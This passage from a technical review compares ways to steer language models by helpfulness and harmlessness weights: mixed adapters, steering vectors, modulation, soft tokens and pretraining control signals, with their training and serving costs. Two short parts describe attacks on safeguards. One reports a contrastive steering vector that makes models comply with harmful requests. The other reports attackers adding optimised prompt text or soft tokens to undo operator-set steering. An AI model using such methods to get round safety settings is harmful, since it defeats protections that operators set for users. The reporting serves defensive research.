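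### Where LambdaMix's lead comes from

The adapter mixture and the reward weights have to vary together during training, as the earlier comparison on the safety task showed. On maths with Qwen3.5-9B, the accuracy span fell from 0.287 to 0.050 when only the mixture varied, and to 0.017 when only the reward weights did. The hypervolume fell from 0.810 to 0.662 and 0.632, respectively. On the safety task, fixing both left a helpfulness span of 0.117, about the same as varying only one. The adapters start with different random values, which could explain why the model trained with both fixed still responded slightly.

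But some of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume has little to do with conditioning. The model with both parts fixed was not trained on different balances, yet it scored 0.8203 on the safety task, compared with 0.7760 for text conditioning. That difference is nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over text conditioning. LambdaMix's helpfulness span was also more than twice that of five models that Karouzos and Aletras trained separately with GRPO, even though two of those were each trained on a single reward. LambdaMix may have learned faster for a reason other than conditioning, such as its second adapter or the adapters' starting values.

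Starting values could also explain Panacea's poor results, including why it barely improved on the untrained model in several tests. Karouzos and Aletras adapted the rival methods to their own training set-up, with a default learning rate of 0.000001 that shrinks over the 500 updates. Their optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a parameter could move by about 0.00025 over the whole run. Panacea's singular values and scale started at zero, so if Panacea used the default rate, they would have stayed about 40 times smaller than the largest singular values that Zhong and colleagues observed. Panacea's other factors also started much smaller than LambdaMix's matrix A. By a rough calculation, the same number of steps could change a layer several hundred times more in LambdaMix than in Panacea. If this explains the poor results, they are weak evidence about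 how well Panacea's mechanism works.

Text conditioning had disadvantages too. Its prompt paired labels such as "pku_helpfulness" with numbers but didn't describe the labels, and Lee and colleagues found that descriptions widened the range of outcomes. In the rewriting task, every prompt asked for a "balanced operating point", which conflicts with lopsided weights. Wang and colleagues also found that text conditioning needed more training than parameter averaging before it became steerable, so 500 updates may have been too few. The wide gap in span is still good evidence that mixing adapters gives control sooner, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare after longer training or with a better prompt.

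Every LambdaMix experiment used two rewards. With more, the model would need more adapters and would have to learn many more balances between rewards. Karouzos and Aletras leave this to future work.

They also didn't test soft tokens, full-size attention conditioning or output-layer conditioning. One of their baselines, PRISM, uses learned prefixes, but each prefix defines a separate version of the model and none encodes w. LambdaMix is closest to attention conditioning because it averages changes to attention matrices, though with far fewer parameters. Its results make it more plausible that attention conditioning would work in current language models, but they aren't direct evidence of how soft tokens would perform.

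## Shifting or rescaling the hidden states

Adapters change the matrices that process a model's hidden states. A program can instead leave the matrices alone and change the hidden states on their way through the model, by steering or by modulation. Steering adds one vector per reward, multiplied by that reward's preference weight:

h′ = h + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂,

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and v₁ and v₂ are the steering vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness. Modulation computes a scale and a shift for every feature, meaning every entry of the hidden state:

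h′ = γ(w) ⊙ h + β(w),

where γ(w) contains the scales, β(w) contains the shifts, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

Suppose one feature tracks how dangerous a request is, with a value of 2 for a question about phishing and 0 for a recipe. Adding 1 gives 3 and 1, so the model treats the recipe as slightly dangerous. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3 and 0, so the recipe's value doesn't change.

Both operations amount to restricted changes in the parameters. If the next step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix M, then

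M(γ ⊙ h + β) = (M diag(γ))h + Mβ,

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the scales on its diagonal. Scaling the features therefore has the same effect as scaling the columns of M, and shifting them adds a constant. If a linear layer computes γ from w, the result is an average of two copies of M that differ only in their column scales. In a model of width 4,096, each reward then has 4,096 scales of its own, compared with about 16.8 million entries in a full copy of M. But the two copies can differ in up to 4,096 independent directions, while the mixed adapters described earlier allow between 2 and 16.

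### Modulation and loss-conditional training

Modulation by preference weights goes back to work on images. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020) replaced a set of models, each trained on one weighting of several losses, with a single model trained on a range of weightings. It used sampled-weight training, with losses in place of rewards. A small conditioning network, trained together with the main one, converts each sampled set of loss weights into scales and shifts.

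*Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes two uses. An image compressor had one loss for image quality and another for file size, and a single model covered a wide range of compromises between them. A network that redraws photographs in an artistic style had five losses, one for preserving the content and four for different aspects of the style. Changing the loss weights altered how strongly it stylised the picture and which elements it added.

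The scales and shifts need few parameters. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) computes them with one linear layer, which has 2d(m + 1) parameters for d features and m rewards. With d = 4,096 and m = 2, each place where the features are modulated needs 24,576 parameters. For tabular data, which has no spatial structure, the paper instead attaches the preference weights to the network's features.

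These modulation experiments and the later comparison with soft tokens in Stable Diffusion all used image models or tabular data. Most language models already multiply each feature by a learned scale when they normalise the hidden states, so a designer could add modulation by letting w adjust those scales. But a language model has to learn from rewards on its sampled answers, which give a noisier signal than a loss computed directly on an image, so training may take longer to make the scales depend on w.

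### Steering vectors from contrasting examples

Developers usually extract steering vectors from a finished model, without training it on sampled preference weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common method, contrastive activation addition. The method pairs each multiple-choice question with two answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. It then runs the model on both versions and records the hidden states at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two versions' hidden states.

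The contrast can also come from the prompts. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) obtained a vector for conciseness by comparing 540 prompts with and without an added instruction such as "Be concise". They obtained a vector that makes the model comply with harmful requests by comparing 260 harmful instructions with 260 harmless ones. They then scaled every vector to length one, so that a number α sets its strength.

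A vector made this way describes how the model's hidden states differ between two sets of text. It has no direct connection to a reward, so adding it may not raise the score a developer cares about.

### Steering vectors from a reward

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, compute the vector from a reward instead. In the terms of a language model, the program samples answers, scores them and calculates

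v = E[(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(y | x)],

where G is the score of answer y, b is a baseline such as the average score, and ∇ₕ is the direction in which changing the hidden state h makes the answer more likely. This resembles the update in sampled-weight training, except that the gradient moves a hidden state and not the parameters.

Poupart and colleagues' simplest test used a small network that moves through a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. They tried to steer it towards each route in turn. None of their tests used a language model.

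| Method | Takes upper route when steered there | Takes lower route when steered there |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Contrastive vector | 41% | 52% |
| Policy gradient vector | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The contrastive vector failed because the network's hidden state at the fork is the same whichever route it then takes. The difference between the two sets is therefore zero at the fork and appears only after the network has taken a route. Similarly, a language model's hidden state at the last token of a prompt is the same whether a helpful or a cautious answer follows. Contrastive methods for language models avoid this problem by including part of the answer or changing the prompt.

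The formula also suits preference weights. If G is the weighted score w₁G₁ + w₂G₂, and the baseline is weighted in the same way, then

v(w) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂.

A developer could compute one vector per reward and mix them for any w to get exactly the vector for the weighted reward. However, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change from the original model, and useful steering may require a large change.

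Poupart and colleagues choose the strength α so that each vector changes the model's action probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. Suppose v₁ and v₂ have equal length and opposite directions. At w = (0.51, 0.49), their mixture is only 2% as long as v₁. Rescaling every mixture to the same KL divergence would bring this one to full strength, so a nearly balanced request would produce a completely one-sided model. Calibrating v₁ and v₂ once, before mixing them, avoids this problem.

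Poupart and colleagues fitted a separate vector for each of three chess tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. Adding all three vectors raised the log-probability of the right move by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.40 when they added only the vector for the puzzle's own tactic. The vectors must have helped with each other's tactics, which vectors for conflicting rewards wouldn't do. Results in simulated football were less consistent. A vector for passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, but a vector fitted in much the same way for another team cut that team's passes from 70 to 28.

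### Adding vectors for different behaviours

Kang and colleagues tested whether vectors for language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests still work when added together. They used two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and tried each vector at four layers and five strengths. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and stayed relevant and coherent.

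Each vector worked alone, but only at the right layer and strength. Language vectors did best at the earliest of the four layers, and the other two did best at or near the second. At the latest layer, language steering scored close to zero in every model at any strength. The best strengths were between 4 and 8 for the Llama models and between 40 and 80 for the Qwen models. A preference weight of 0.7 therefore needs a scale tuned for the model and behaviour before it can serve as a strength.

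Kang and colleagues combined vectors by adding each one at the layer where it worked best. The language and compliance vectors together beat written instructions on average in all four models, while the language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than written instructions. All three vectors together also beat written instructions. But written instructions were a weak baseline in the tests that included compliance, because the models often refused harmful requests when the instructions were in the prompt.

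Even some of the successes were poor answers. A user asked the Llama 8B model, steered towards German and conciseness, how vaccines work and what herd immunity is. The model replied in broken German that vaccines protect against infections, so there is no illness and no pain, and it left out herd immunity.

Kang and colleagues connect these results to the angles between the vectors. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, so adding one vector hardly changed the hidden state in the direction of the other. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just three pairs of attributes. Adding vectors almost always failed in the tests of Radevski and colleagues, so whether a combination works can depend on the choice of layers and strengths, or on how strict the test is.

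### Preference weights as steering strengths

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) come closest to using steering for preference weights. Their model answers questions about climate policy, and w sets how much the answers emphasize accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future generations. They obtained a vector for each value by comparing the model's hidden states with and without a prompt describing a person who holds that value.

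These vectors overlapped heavily, with pairwise cosine similarities typically between 0.70 and 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose two vectors of length one have a similarity of 0.7, and the user asks for w = (0.7, 0.3). The shift along the first vector is 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, and along the second it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.79. The user asked for more than twice as much of the first value but gets an almost even mixture. Scaling up the vectors doesn't help, because both shifts grow by the same factor.

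To correct this, Pan and colleagues put the similarities into a matrix G and replace w with G⁻¹w. In the example, the coefficients become 0.96 and −0.37. The shifts are then exactly 0.7 and 0.3, because subtracting some of the second vector cancels the excess shift that the first one adds along it.

In a test of the correction on Llama 3.2 3B, judges said whether a steered answer emphasised a value more than an unsteered one. If steering had no effect, they would say yes half the time.

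| Method | Target value emphasised more | Other values emphasised more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors added directly | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Vectors added after correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference, but mostly by reducing the emphasis on the other values. The target value gained little, and a user might not notice a change that judges detect in 57% of comparisons. G also describes the vectors at only one layer, and the rest of the model can mix their effects again. Directions taken from classifiers barely overlapped before any correction, yet they produced a difference of only 5.8 points.

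This comparison only tests steering towards one value at a time, so it doesn't show whether weights of (0.7, 0.3) produce an answer between those for (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The four values also don't conflict as sharply as helpfulness and harmlessness can.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) varies the strengths of helpfulness and harmlessness gradually, but it adds its vectors to the model's parameters rather than its hidden states. In its experiments, the trade-offs between the two were only mild, and their vectors had a moderate positive similarity. If steering vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness overlap in the same way, they would need a correction like the one Pan and colleagues use.

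### Fixed shifts and shifts that depend on the prompt

The program adds a steering vector at full strength at every position it modifies, so a long prompt can't dilute the vector as it can dilute a soft token. But the shift is also the same for every prompt, whereas a soft token's influence depends on how much attention it gets.

Later layers can still respond differently to the same shift. As with soft tokens, the shift can draw the next layer's attention towards some words, but it can't change how that layer compares two positions. Modulation can change this comparison, even in the first layer, because it rescales the features before the layer and so changes how much each one counts.

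Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out what a fixed vector loses compared with mixed adapters. Let h(x, w) be the hidden state for prompt x when a model mixes two adapters with strengths w₁ and w₂. For small strengths,

h(x, w) ≈ h(x, 0) + w₁ ∂h/∂w₁ + w₂ ∂h/∂w₂,

with the derivatives taken at zero. This already looks like steering, except that the derivatives depend on x. Kunda and colleagues average them over many prompts to get one fixed vector per adapter.

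The approximation has two sources of error, curvature and averaging. The bound on the curvature error grows with the square of the strengths. To see the averaging error, suppose the harmlessness adapter shifts a feature by 2 for dangerous questions and by 0 for ordinary ones, and half the prompts are of each kind. The fixed vector shifts the feature by 1 for every prompt, which is too little for the dangerous questions and too much for the ordinary ones.

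Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors still control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. They also train extra low-rank terms, multiplied by products such as w₁w₂, which can correct the mixture when several behaviours are active. They train these terms to match a mixture of the separate models' log-probabilities for each token. For preference weights, that target would impose the same straight-line limit as output-layer conditioning, so it would be better to train the terms on the weighted reward.

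The vector can also be generated from the prompt. *HyperSteer* (2025) uses a hypernetwork to produce steering vectors, and some versions depend on the input as well as on the requested concept. A designer could give such a network w instead of the concept, but would have to train it.

### Steering just before the output layer

Adding a vector to the last hidden state shows how steering relates to output-layer conditioning. If W is the output matrix and b its constant term, the logits change from Wh + b to

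W(h + u) + b = Wh + b + Wu.

The vector u therefore shifts the logits by Wu. If u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, the log-odds between two next tokens change linearly with w, as they do in output-layer conditioning. The slope can vary with context in output-layer conditioning, but here it is the same in every context because u₁ and u₂ are fixed. If the harmlessness vector raises the logit of "Sorry" by 2 relative to "Sure", it multiplies the odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" by about 7.4, whatever the user asked and however much of the answer the model has already written.

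In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed shift with a separate vector for each position in the answer, and they find new vectors for each prompt. Their method repeatedly generates several answers, scores them with a reward and adjusts the vectors to favour the better ones. A penalty limits how much the vectors disturb the model. For a vector u, the penalty is half the variance of the logit shifts Wu, measured under the model's original token probabilities. Raising every logit by 5, for instance, incurs no penalty because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

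The method achieved the highest average reward in five of seven tests and tied for the highest in a sixth. The comparison methods included picking the best of an equal number of ordinary answers. The penalty seems to matter. Removing it in a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model lowered the reward from 9.60 to 9.31 and more than tripled the KL divergence from the original model, from 47.5 to 162.2. The reward model used in that test also guided the search, so the scores may overstate how much the answers improved.

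These vectors are specific to one reward and one prompt. A developer could use w·R as the reward, but would have to repeat the search whenever the prompt or the weights changed.

### Building the control signal into pretraining

Steering and soft tokens usually have to work with a model that never learned to expect them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead give the model a control signal from the start of its training. Without one, a model has to infer from the context c what kind of text it is reading. If f is the kind of text, the probability of the next token t is

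p(t | c) = Σ p(t | c, f) p(f | c),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds. Anyone who writes the context can influence p(f | c), so a few sentences in the style of an internet forum can make the model continue like one. If the model receives f directly, its prediction is p(t | c, f), and the context no longer decides f.

Castillo and colleagues described each stretch of training text with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's hidden states into separate features. They filtered and grouped 65,536 features into 844 units with descriptions in ordinary language. An encoder processes the units present in the upcoming text and some that are absent. The language model receives the encoder's output through cross-attention, a separate attention step, but nothing in the text can change that output. To make the signal more useful, they spliced documents together,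 so the earlier text was often little help in predicting what came next.

Without steering, the model predicts its own control signal for the next stretch of text. Steering blends this prediction with a target signal, and the proportions set the strength. The target can come from example texts or a one-sentence description.

The main model, Mancelle-3B, followed requested concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B did with prompts, steering vectors or adapters. A version of Pythia that Castillo and colleagues trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt did even better. But the separate signal worked better when an attacker added text to the prompt to undo the steering. One attacker searched for effective wording, and another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

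| Model and form of control | Concept score kept after the search | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow written instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a list of features and levels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

When an attacker added optimised soft tokens to the prompt, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, while the two trained versions of Pythia kept between 33% and 42%. But attacks that directly changed the hidden states weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. The separate signal also did better in a smaller pair of models trained on the same data with almost the same number of parameters, so differences between Mancelle and Pythia are less likely to explain the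 result.

Mancelle-3B scored slightly below the Pythia model on general benchmarks. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the training text nearly ten times, which they did because labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

This kind of protection would matter if one person sets the preference weights and another writes the prompt. For example, the operator of a children's homework site might put most of the weight on harmlessness, and a pupil could try to persuade the model to ignore that setting. With cross-attention, the signal also doesn't compete with the prompt for attention, so a long conversation shouldn't dilute it as it can dilute soft tokens.

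But the 844 units describe what a text contains, not how much each reward counts. A version pretrained on text labelled with reward scores would learn to follow target scores, as Rewards-in-Context does. To make it follow the preference weights w, a developer could feed w through the encoder and continue training with sampled weights.

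## What each mechanism costs to train and to run

Making a model steerable by building a control signal into pretraining takes a lot of computation. The other mechanisms can be added to a finished model, but they differ in how many trainable parameters, training steps and sampled answers they need, how much memory they use, and how much work they add to each request. A mechanism can need little of one resource and a lot of another. Soft tokens, for instance, have very few parameters, but training them with rewards can take almost as much computation per answer as training the whole model.

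Llama 2 7B makes a convenient example for calculating these costs. It has 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of width 4,096.

### Why few trainable parameters don't make training cheap

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate an answer before the reward models can score it. As a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, and computing the gradients takes another four. Two of those four carry the training signal back through the hidden states, and the other two compute how each parameter should change. Suppose the two reward models are each as large as the language model.

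| Work for each token of an answer | Training the whole model | Training only soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Starting model's probabilities, for the KL penalty | 2 | 2 |
| Scoring with two reward models | 4 | 4 |
| Running the answer through the model for training | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients of the hidden states | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients of the parameters | 2 | almost 0 |
| Total operations per parameter | 14 | about 12 |

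By this count, freezing the model saves only about 14%. Soft tokens enter at the input, so the gradient must pass back through every layer to reach them. Low-rank adapters save about the same amount. With a steering vector near the last layer, the gradient could stop there, but the model would still have to generate answers and the reward models would still have to score them.

Writing answers also takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, because the model writes one token at a time and reads all its parameters from memory for each one, whereas training can process a whole answer at once. Scoring can also take a lot of compute. In most of the experiments of Wang and colleagues, each learned reward model had 770 million parameters, three and a half times as many as the summariser.

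Freezing the model saves much more memory. A common training set-up keeps 16 bytes for each trainable parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimiser's running averages. Training all of Llama 2 7B therefore takes about 108 GB, while a frozen copy takes 13.5 GB. With two rewards, attention conditioning would need about 142 GB and full conditioning about 216 GB. These figures leave out the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. With its adapters or soft tokens switched off, a frozen model can also serve as the starting model in the KL penalty, so training doesn't need a second copy.

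Once the model is frozen, however, shrinking the trainable part further saves little memory. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports a peak of 16.5 GB when training a low-rank adapter on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The model's own parameters would account for 13.5 GB of that at two bytes each. A rank-8 adapter with 20 million parameters needs about 0.3 GB for training, so replacing it with a 245,760-parameter soft-token encoder would save at most that much.

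### Training steps and sampled answers

Wang and colleagues compared how quickly each mechanism became steerable in their 220-million-parameter summariser, in training runs of up to 90,000 steps. Full and attention conditioning were already steerable at 10,000 steps. Text conditioning took about 60,000, and even then its outcomes covered a narrower range than those of full conditioning at 10,000. Output-layer conditioning was similarly slow.

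Each step used 32 articles. With one summary per article, training samples 320,000 summaries in 10,000 steps and 1.92 million in 60,000. A run of 30,000 steps took eight hours on 16 of Google's TPU-v5e chips, including an evaluation of about an hour every 10,000 steps. Training alone therefore took roughly five hours, or 0.6 seconds per step. At that speed, 10,000 steps take about 1 hour 40 minutes and 60,000 steps take ten hours.

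In the test with the three-billion-parameter summariser, output-layer conditioning collapsed to a small region. Short training may have contributed to this, alongside the limits of the mechanism itself, because the test ran for only 6,000 steps and output-layer conditioning had needed far longer in the smaller model.

Karouzos and Aletras used far fewer answers. They trained their method, LambdaMix, for 500 updates with 64 answers per update, eight for each of eight prompts. They compare its budget on the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with those of other approaches.

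| Method | Training runs | Sampled answers | Adapter parameters stored | Settings offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Text conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Merging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| HoE (adapters chosen by a router) | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

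The differences in stored parameters hardly matter, since LambdaMix's extra 6.6 million take up about 13 MB, compared with roughly 18 GB for the model. The number of answers generated during training matters much more. At the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, training five specialists could generate up to 164 million tokens, and training LambdaMix up to 33 million. But any mechanism trained on sampled preference weights could achieve the same reduction, as text conditioning does in the table. Karouzos and Aletras don't report how long the runs took.

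The small budget may partly explain why text conditioning was less steerable than LambdaMix, since text conditioning needed about 60 times as many answers to become steerable in Wang and colleagues' tests. Modern Qwen models probably learn the meaning of a written instruction faster than a small T5 summariser, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Scale, starting values and stability

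Soft tokens became a popular way to adapt models after *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). Lester and colleagues trained a separate set of soft tokens for each task while keeping the T5 models frozen. This lagged behind full training in small models but roughly matched it in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. Initializing the soft tokens with the embeddings of real words worked better than using random values, except in the largest model, where the choice made little difference. These results suggested that training soft tokens would get easier as models grew.

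In later work, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe prefixes as less accurate and less stable than adapters on modern models. They trained length-32 prefixes and rank-64 adapters on one example per class and averaged accuracy over five trials.

| Task | Llama 2 7B, prefix | Llama 2 7B, adapter | Qwen2.5 3B, prefix | Qwen2.5 3B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 21.2% | 26.8% |
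| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 61.3% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| BigBench | 21.3% | 67.4% | 52.0% | 61.4% |

The gap was wider in the larger model, the opposite of what Lester and colleagues' results would suggest, but the two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. The comparison also used only one example per class, whereas a preference-weight encoder could train on thousands of scored answers.

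Whether a prefix or an adapter trained faster depended on the model. Llama 2 7B trained at 6.28 steps per second with a prefix and 8.22 with a rank-32 adapter. The Qwen model trained faster with the prefix, at 7.94 steps per second compared with 6.54.

### Training soft tokens by reinforcement learning

The closest evidence on how much compute it takes to train soft tokens with rewards comes from Xu, Chen and Chen's *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026). They froze Qwen models with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained only two blocks of 32 soft tokens on mathematics problems. The reward came from a program that checked whether the final answer was correct. Training took 300 steps on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory.

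Each block started from the embeddings of a written strategy. One told the model to introduce variables and solve equations exactly, and the other told it to divide the problem into cases. Since both blocks pursued the same reward, they could easily have ended up doing the same thing. To keep them apart, Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess which block had produced an answer, and changed the reward to

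R(x, y) + 0.01 log q(z | x, y),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q(z | x, y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right block z. If that probability rises from 50% to 90%, the reward increases by only about 0.006. But GRPO, the training algorithm, standardises the scores within each group of answers, so even this small bonus can decide the update when every answer in the group is correct.

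The table gives accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, averaged over four answers per problem. The second column uses the written strategies before any training.

| Model | Untrained | Written strategies | Trained soft tokens | With the bonus | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.9% | 34.4% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.0% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
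| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 33.6% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 65.3% |

With the bonus, soft tokens achieved 64% of full training's gain in the smallest model, 69% in the middle one and 23% in the largest. Here too, a larger model didn't make soft tokens more competitive.

The benefit of the bonus is less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate run on the smallest model, Xu and colleagues trained a single block, so the classifier had nothing to distinguish. That block scored 40.3%, well above the two blocks trained without the bonus. Some of the difference between methods may therefore be variation between training runs. The single block also did much better than one trained by imitating worked solutions, which scored 28.5% and was worse than the untrained model.

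On AMC, a benchmark of competition problems, the written strategies used as starting text raised the 8B model's accuracy from 18.6% to 31.2% on their own, and training with the bonus added only about one point more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on these texts, which someone has to write and may need to revise for other subjects. For preference weights, a developer could start each reward's block from a short description of that reward, such as an instruction to avoid harmful advice.

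The learning rate would also need separate tuning. Xu and colleagues used 0.0005, 500 times the rate Karouzos and Aletras used for their adapters. At the adapters' rate, 300 steps would move each entry of a soft token by at most about 0.0003, so an encoder trained that way might fail because of the learning rate rather than the mechanism.

Xu and colleagues report that their method used three to six times fewer GPU-hours than training all the parameters, although it trained over 15,000 times fewer values. They explain that generating answers still takes more compute with a larger model, while full training also has to compute gradients and optimiser updates for every parameter.

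Even a threefold saving is more than the operation counts explain. Without a KL penalty or reward models, full training needs about eight operations per parameter for each token. Soft tokens need about six, or eight with the extra run for the classifier. The rest of the saving probably comes from memory. Full training had to use a different number of GPUs, and splitting a model across several GPUs adds communication and waiting. A team that already has to use many GPUs for a very large frozen model might save less.

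None of these soft tokens depended on preference weights, but they show that rewards alone can train useful soft tokens without changing the model. An encoder for preference weights has one advantage over the two blocks, because different settings of w reward different answers, and training therefore pushes the encoder to vary its output. This pressure is weak when the rewards rarely conflict. A classifier that predicts w from the answer could strengthen it, but might also encourage superficial differences, such as a different opening phrase for each setting.

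### Serving 32 users with 32 settings

A GPU usually answers many requests together. It reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them to produce the next token of every answer in the batch. Suppose 32 people send requests to Llama 2 7B at the same moment, each with different preference weights w.

This is easy with soft tokens. The encoder computes 32 blocks, the program puts each one in front of its user's prompt, and the same parameters process all 32 sequences. The stored keys and values take about 0.5 MB per token, so twenty soft tokens need 10.5 MB per user, or 0.34 GB for the whole batch. Text conditioning works the same way, with a few dozen ordinary tokens per user.

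Attention conditioning is harder to batch, because each w gives a different set of averaged attention parameters. One set takes 4.3 GB, so the sets for 32 users with different weights take 137 GB, ten times as much as the model. The program could instead process one user at a time, but this is slower. On a GPU that reads 2,000 GB per second, one pass through the parameters takes at least 6.7 milliseconds. A shared batch can produce a token for all 32 users in about that time, while 32 separate passes take about 0.2 seconds.

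The program can avoid both problems by leaving the copies unaveraged. For any input vector h,

(w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂)h = w₁(Q₁h) + w₂(Q₂h),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two copies of a query matrix. It can multiply each user's vectors by both copies and then mix the results with that user's weights. With two rewards, this takes 4.3 GB for the second copy and about a third more computation per token. Each additional reward adds the same again. Output-layer conditioning can use the same trick with a second copy of only 0.26 GB.

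Low-rank adapters make it much cheaper. The program computes

W₀h + c(w₁B₁A₁h + w₂B₂A₂h),

so all users share the large matrix W₀ and only the small terms depend on w. For two rank-8 adapters, the extra multiplications come to about 0.6% of the model's own, though small matrices use a GPU less efficiently than this suggests. If everyone uses the same w, Karouzos and Aletras point out, the operator can merge the mixture into the model's parameters before generation. The adapters then add no work at all.

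Soft tokens can't be eliminated in this way because they remain in the sequence for every request, but the delay they cause should be small. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured the time between tokens with and without a prefix, which, like soft tokens, adds positions to attention. With the prefix, the time rose from 25.1 to 25.7 milliseconds in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 135 to 138 milliseconds in a 72-billion-parameter one.

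The same problem arises in training. Wang and colleagues drew one w for each batch of 32 articles because averaging the parameters once per batch was more efficient. They did the same for text conditioning, "for consistency", although text could have used a different w for every article without extra computation. Over 30,000 steps, each model therefore trained on 30,000 draws of w, when the text model could have trained on 960,000.

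Sharing one w across a whole batch may have slowed text conditioning down, because each update pushes the model towards a single balance and the next may push it back. With a mixed batch, a single update would also train the model to write different summaries for different digits. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether mixing helps, so a fair comparison of soft tokens with attention conditioning should try both ways of drawing w. With GRPO, only the answers to the same prompt need to share a w, so an update like LambdaMix's could include eight settings of w.

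### Reusing stored keys and values

Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Operators can also share this store between users whose prompts begin with the same text, such as a homework site's instructions. In Llama 2 7B, 2,000 tokens of instructions take about 1 GB. Many newer models store less per token, but the comparison between mechanisms stays the same.

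If soft tokens come before the instructions, the instructions' stored keys and values depend on w, so the site would need 32 versions, or about 34 GB, for 32 settings. Placing the soft tokens after the instructions would allow one shared version, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. But w then couldn't affect how the model processes the instructions. In tests on an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, Xu and colleagues found that written strategies helped more when placed before the question than after it. Position might matter less for trained soft tokens.

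With attention conditioning or mixed adapters, the stored keys and values depend on w no matter where the instructions are. If a user moves the helpfulness slider halfway through a conversation, the program has to reprocess the entire conversation to get the same result as a fresh start. The same is true of soft tokens at the beginning, but soft tokens just before the latest question would require reprocessing only from that point.

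With output-layer conditioning, the hidden states don't depend on w, so a user can change w between two tokens without recomputing the stored keys and values. Steering just before the output layer has the same advantage. These mechanisms make w easiest to adjust, but they also let it affect the least computation, because they apply it so late in the model.

### Costs side by side

The calculated columns are for Llama 2 7B with two rewards. Soft tokens and prefixes have 20 positions and a linear encoder, adapters have rank 8 in every layer, and modulation acts at two places per layer. Text conditioning uses a 50-token instruction and one adapter. Training memory leaves out intermediate results. The serving column is for a batch of 32 users with different settings, and it counts unaveraged copies where the mechanism allows them. The measured results come from other models and tasks, so they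 don't rank the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Extra parameters for w (calculated) | Training memory (calculated) | Extra serving memory (calculated) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text conditioning | None | 13.8 GB | 0.8 GB | Steerable at about 60,000 steps |
| Soft tokens, frozen model | 245,760 | 13.5 GB | 0.34 GB | 3 to 6 times fewer GPU-hours than full training, without w |
| Prefix, frozen model | 15.7 million | 13.7 GB | 0.34 GB | 2 to 3% more time per token, without w |
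| Full conditioning | 6.7 billion | 216 GB | 13.5 GB | Steerable at 10,000 steps |
| Attention conditioning | 2.1 billion | 142 GB | 4.3 GB | Steerable at 10,000 steps |
| Output-layer conditioning | 131 million | 110 GB | 0.26 GB | About as slow to train as text |
| One adapter per reward | 40 million | 14.1 GB | 0.08 GB | 32,000 answers in one run |
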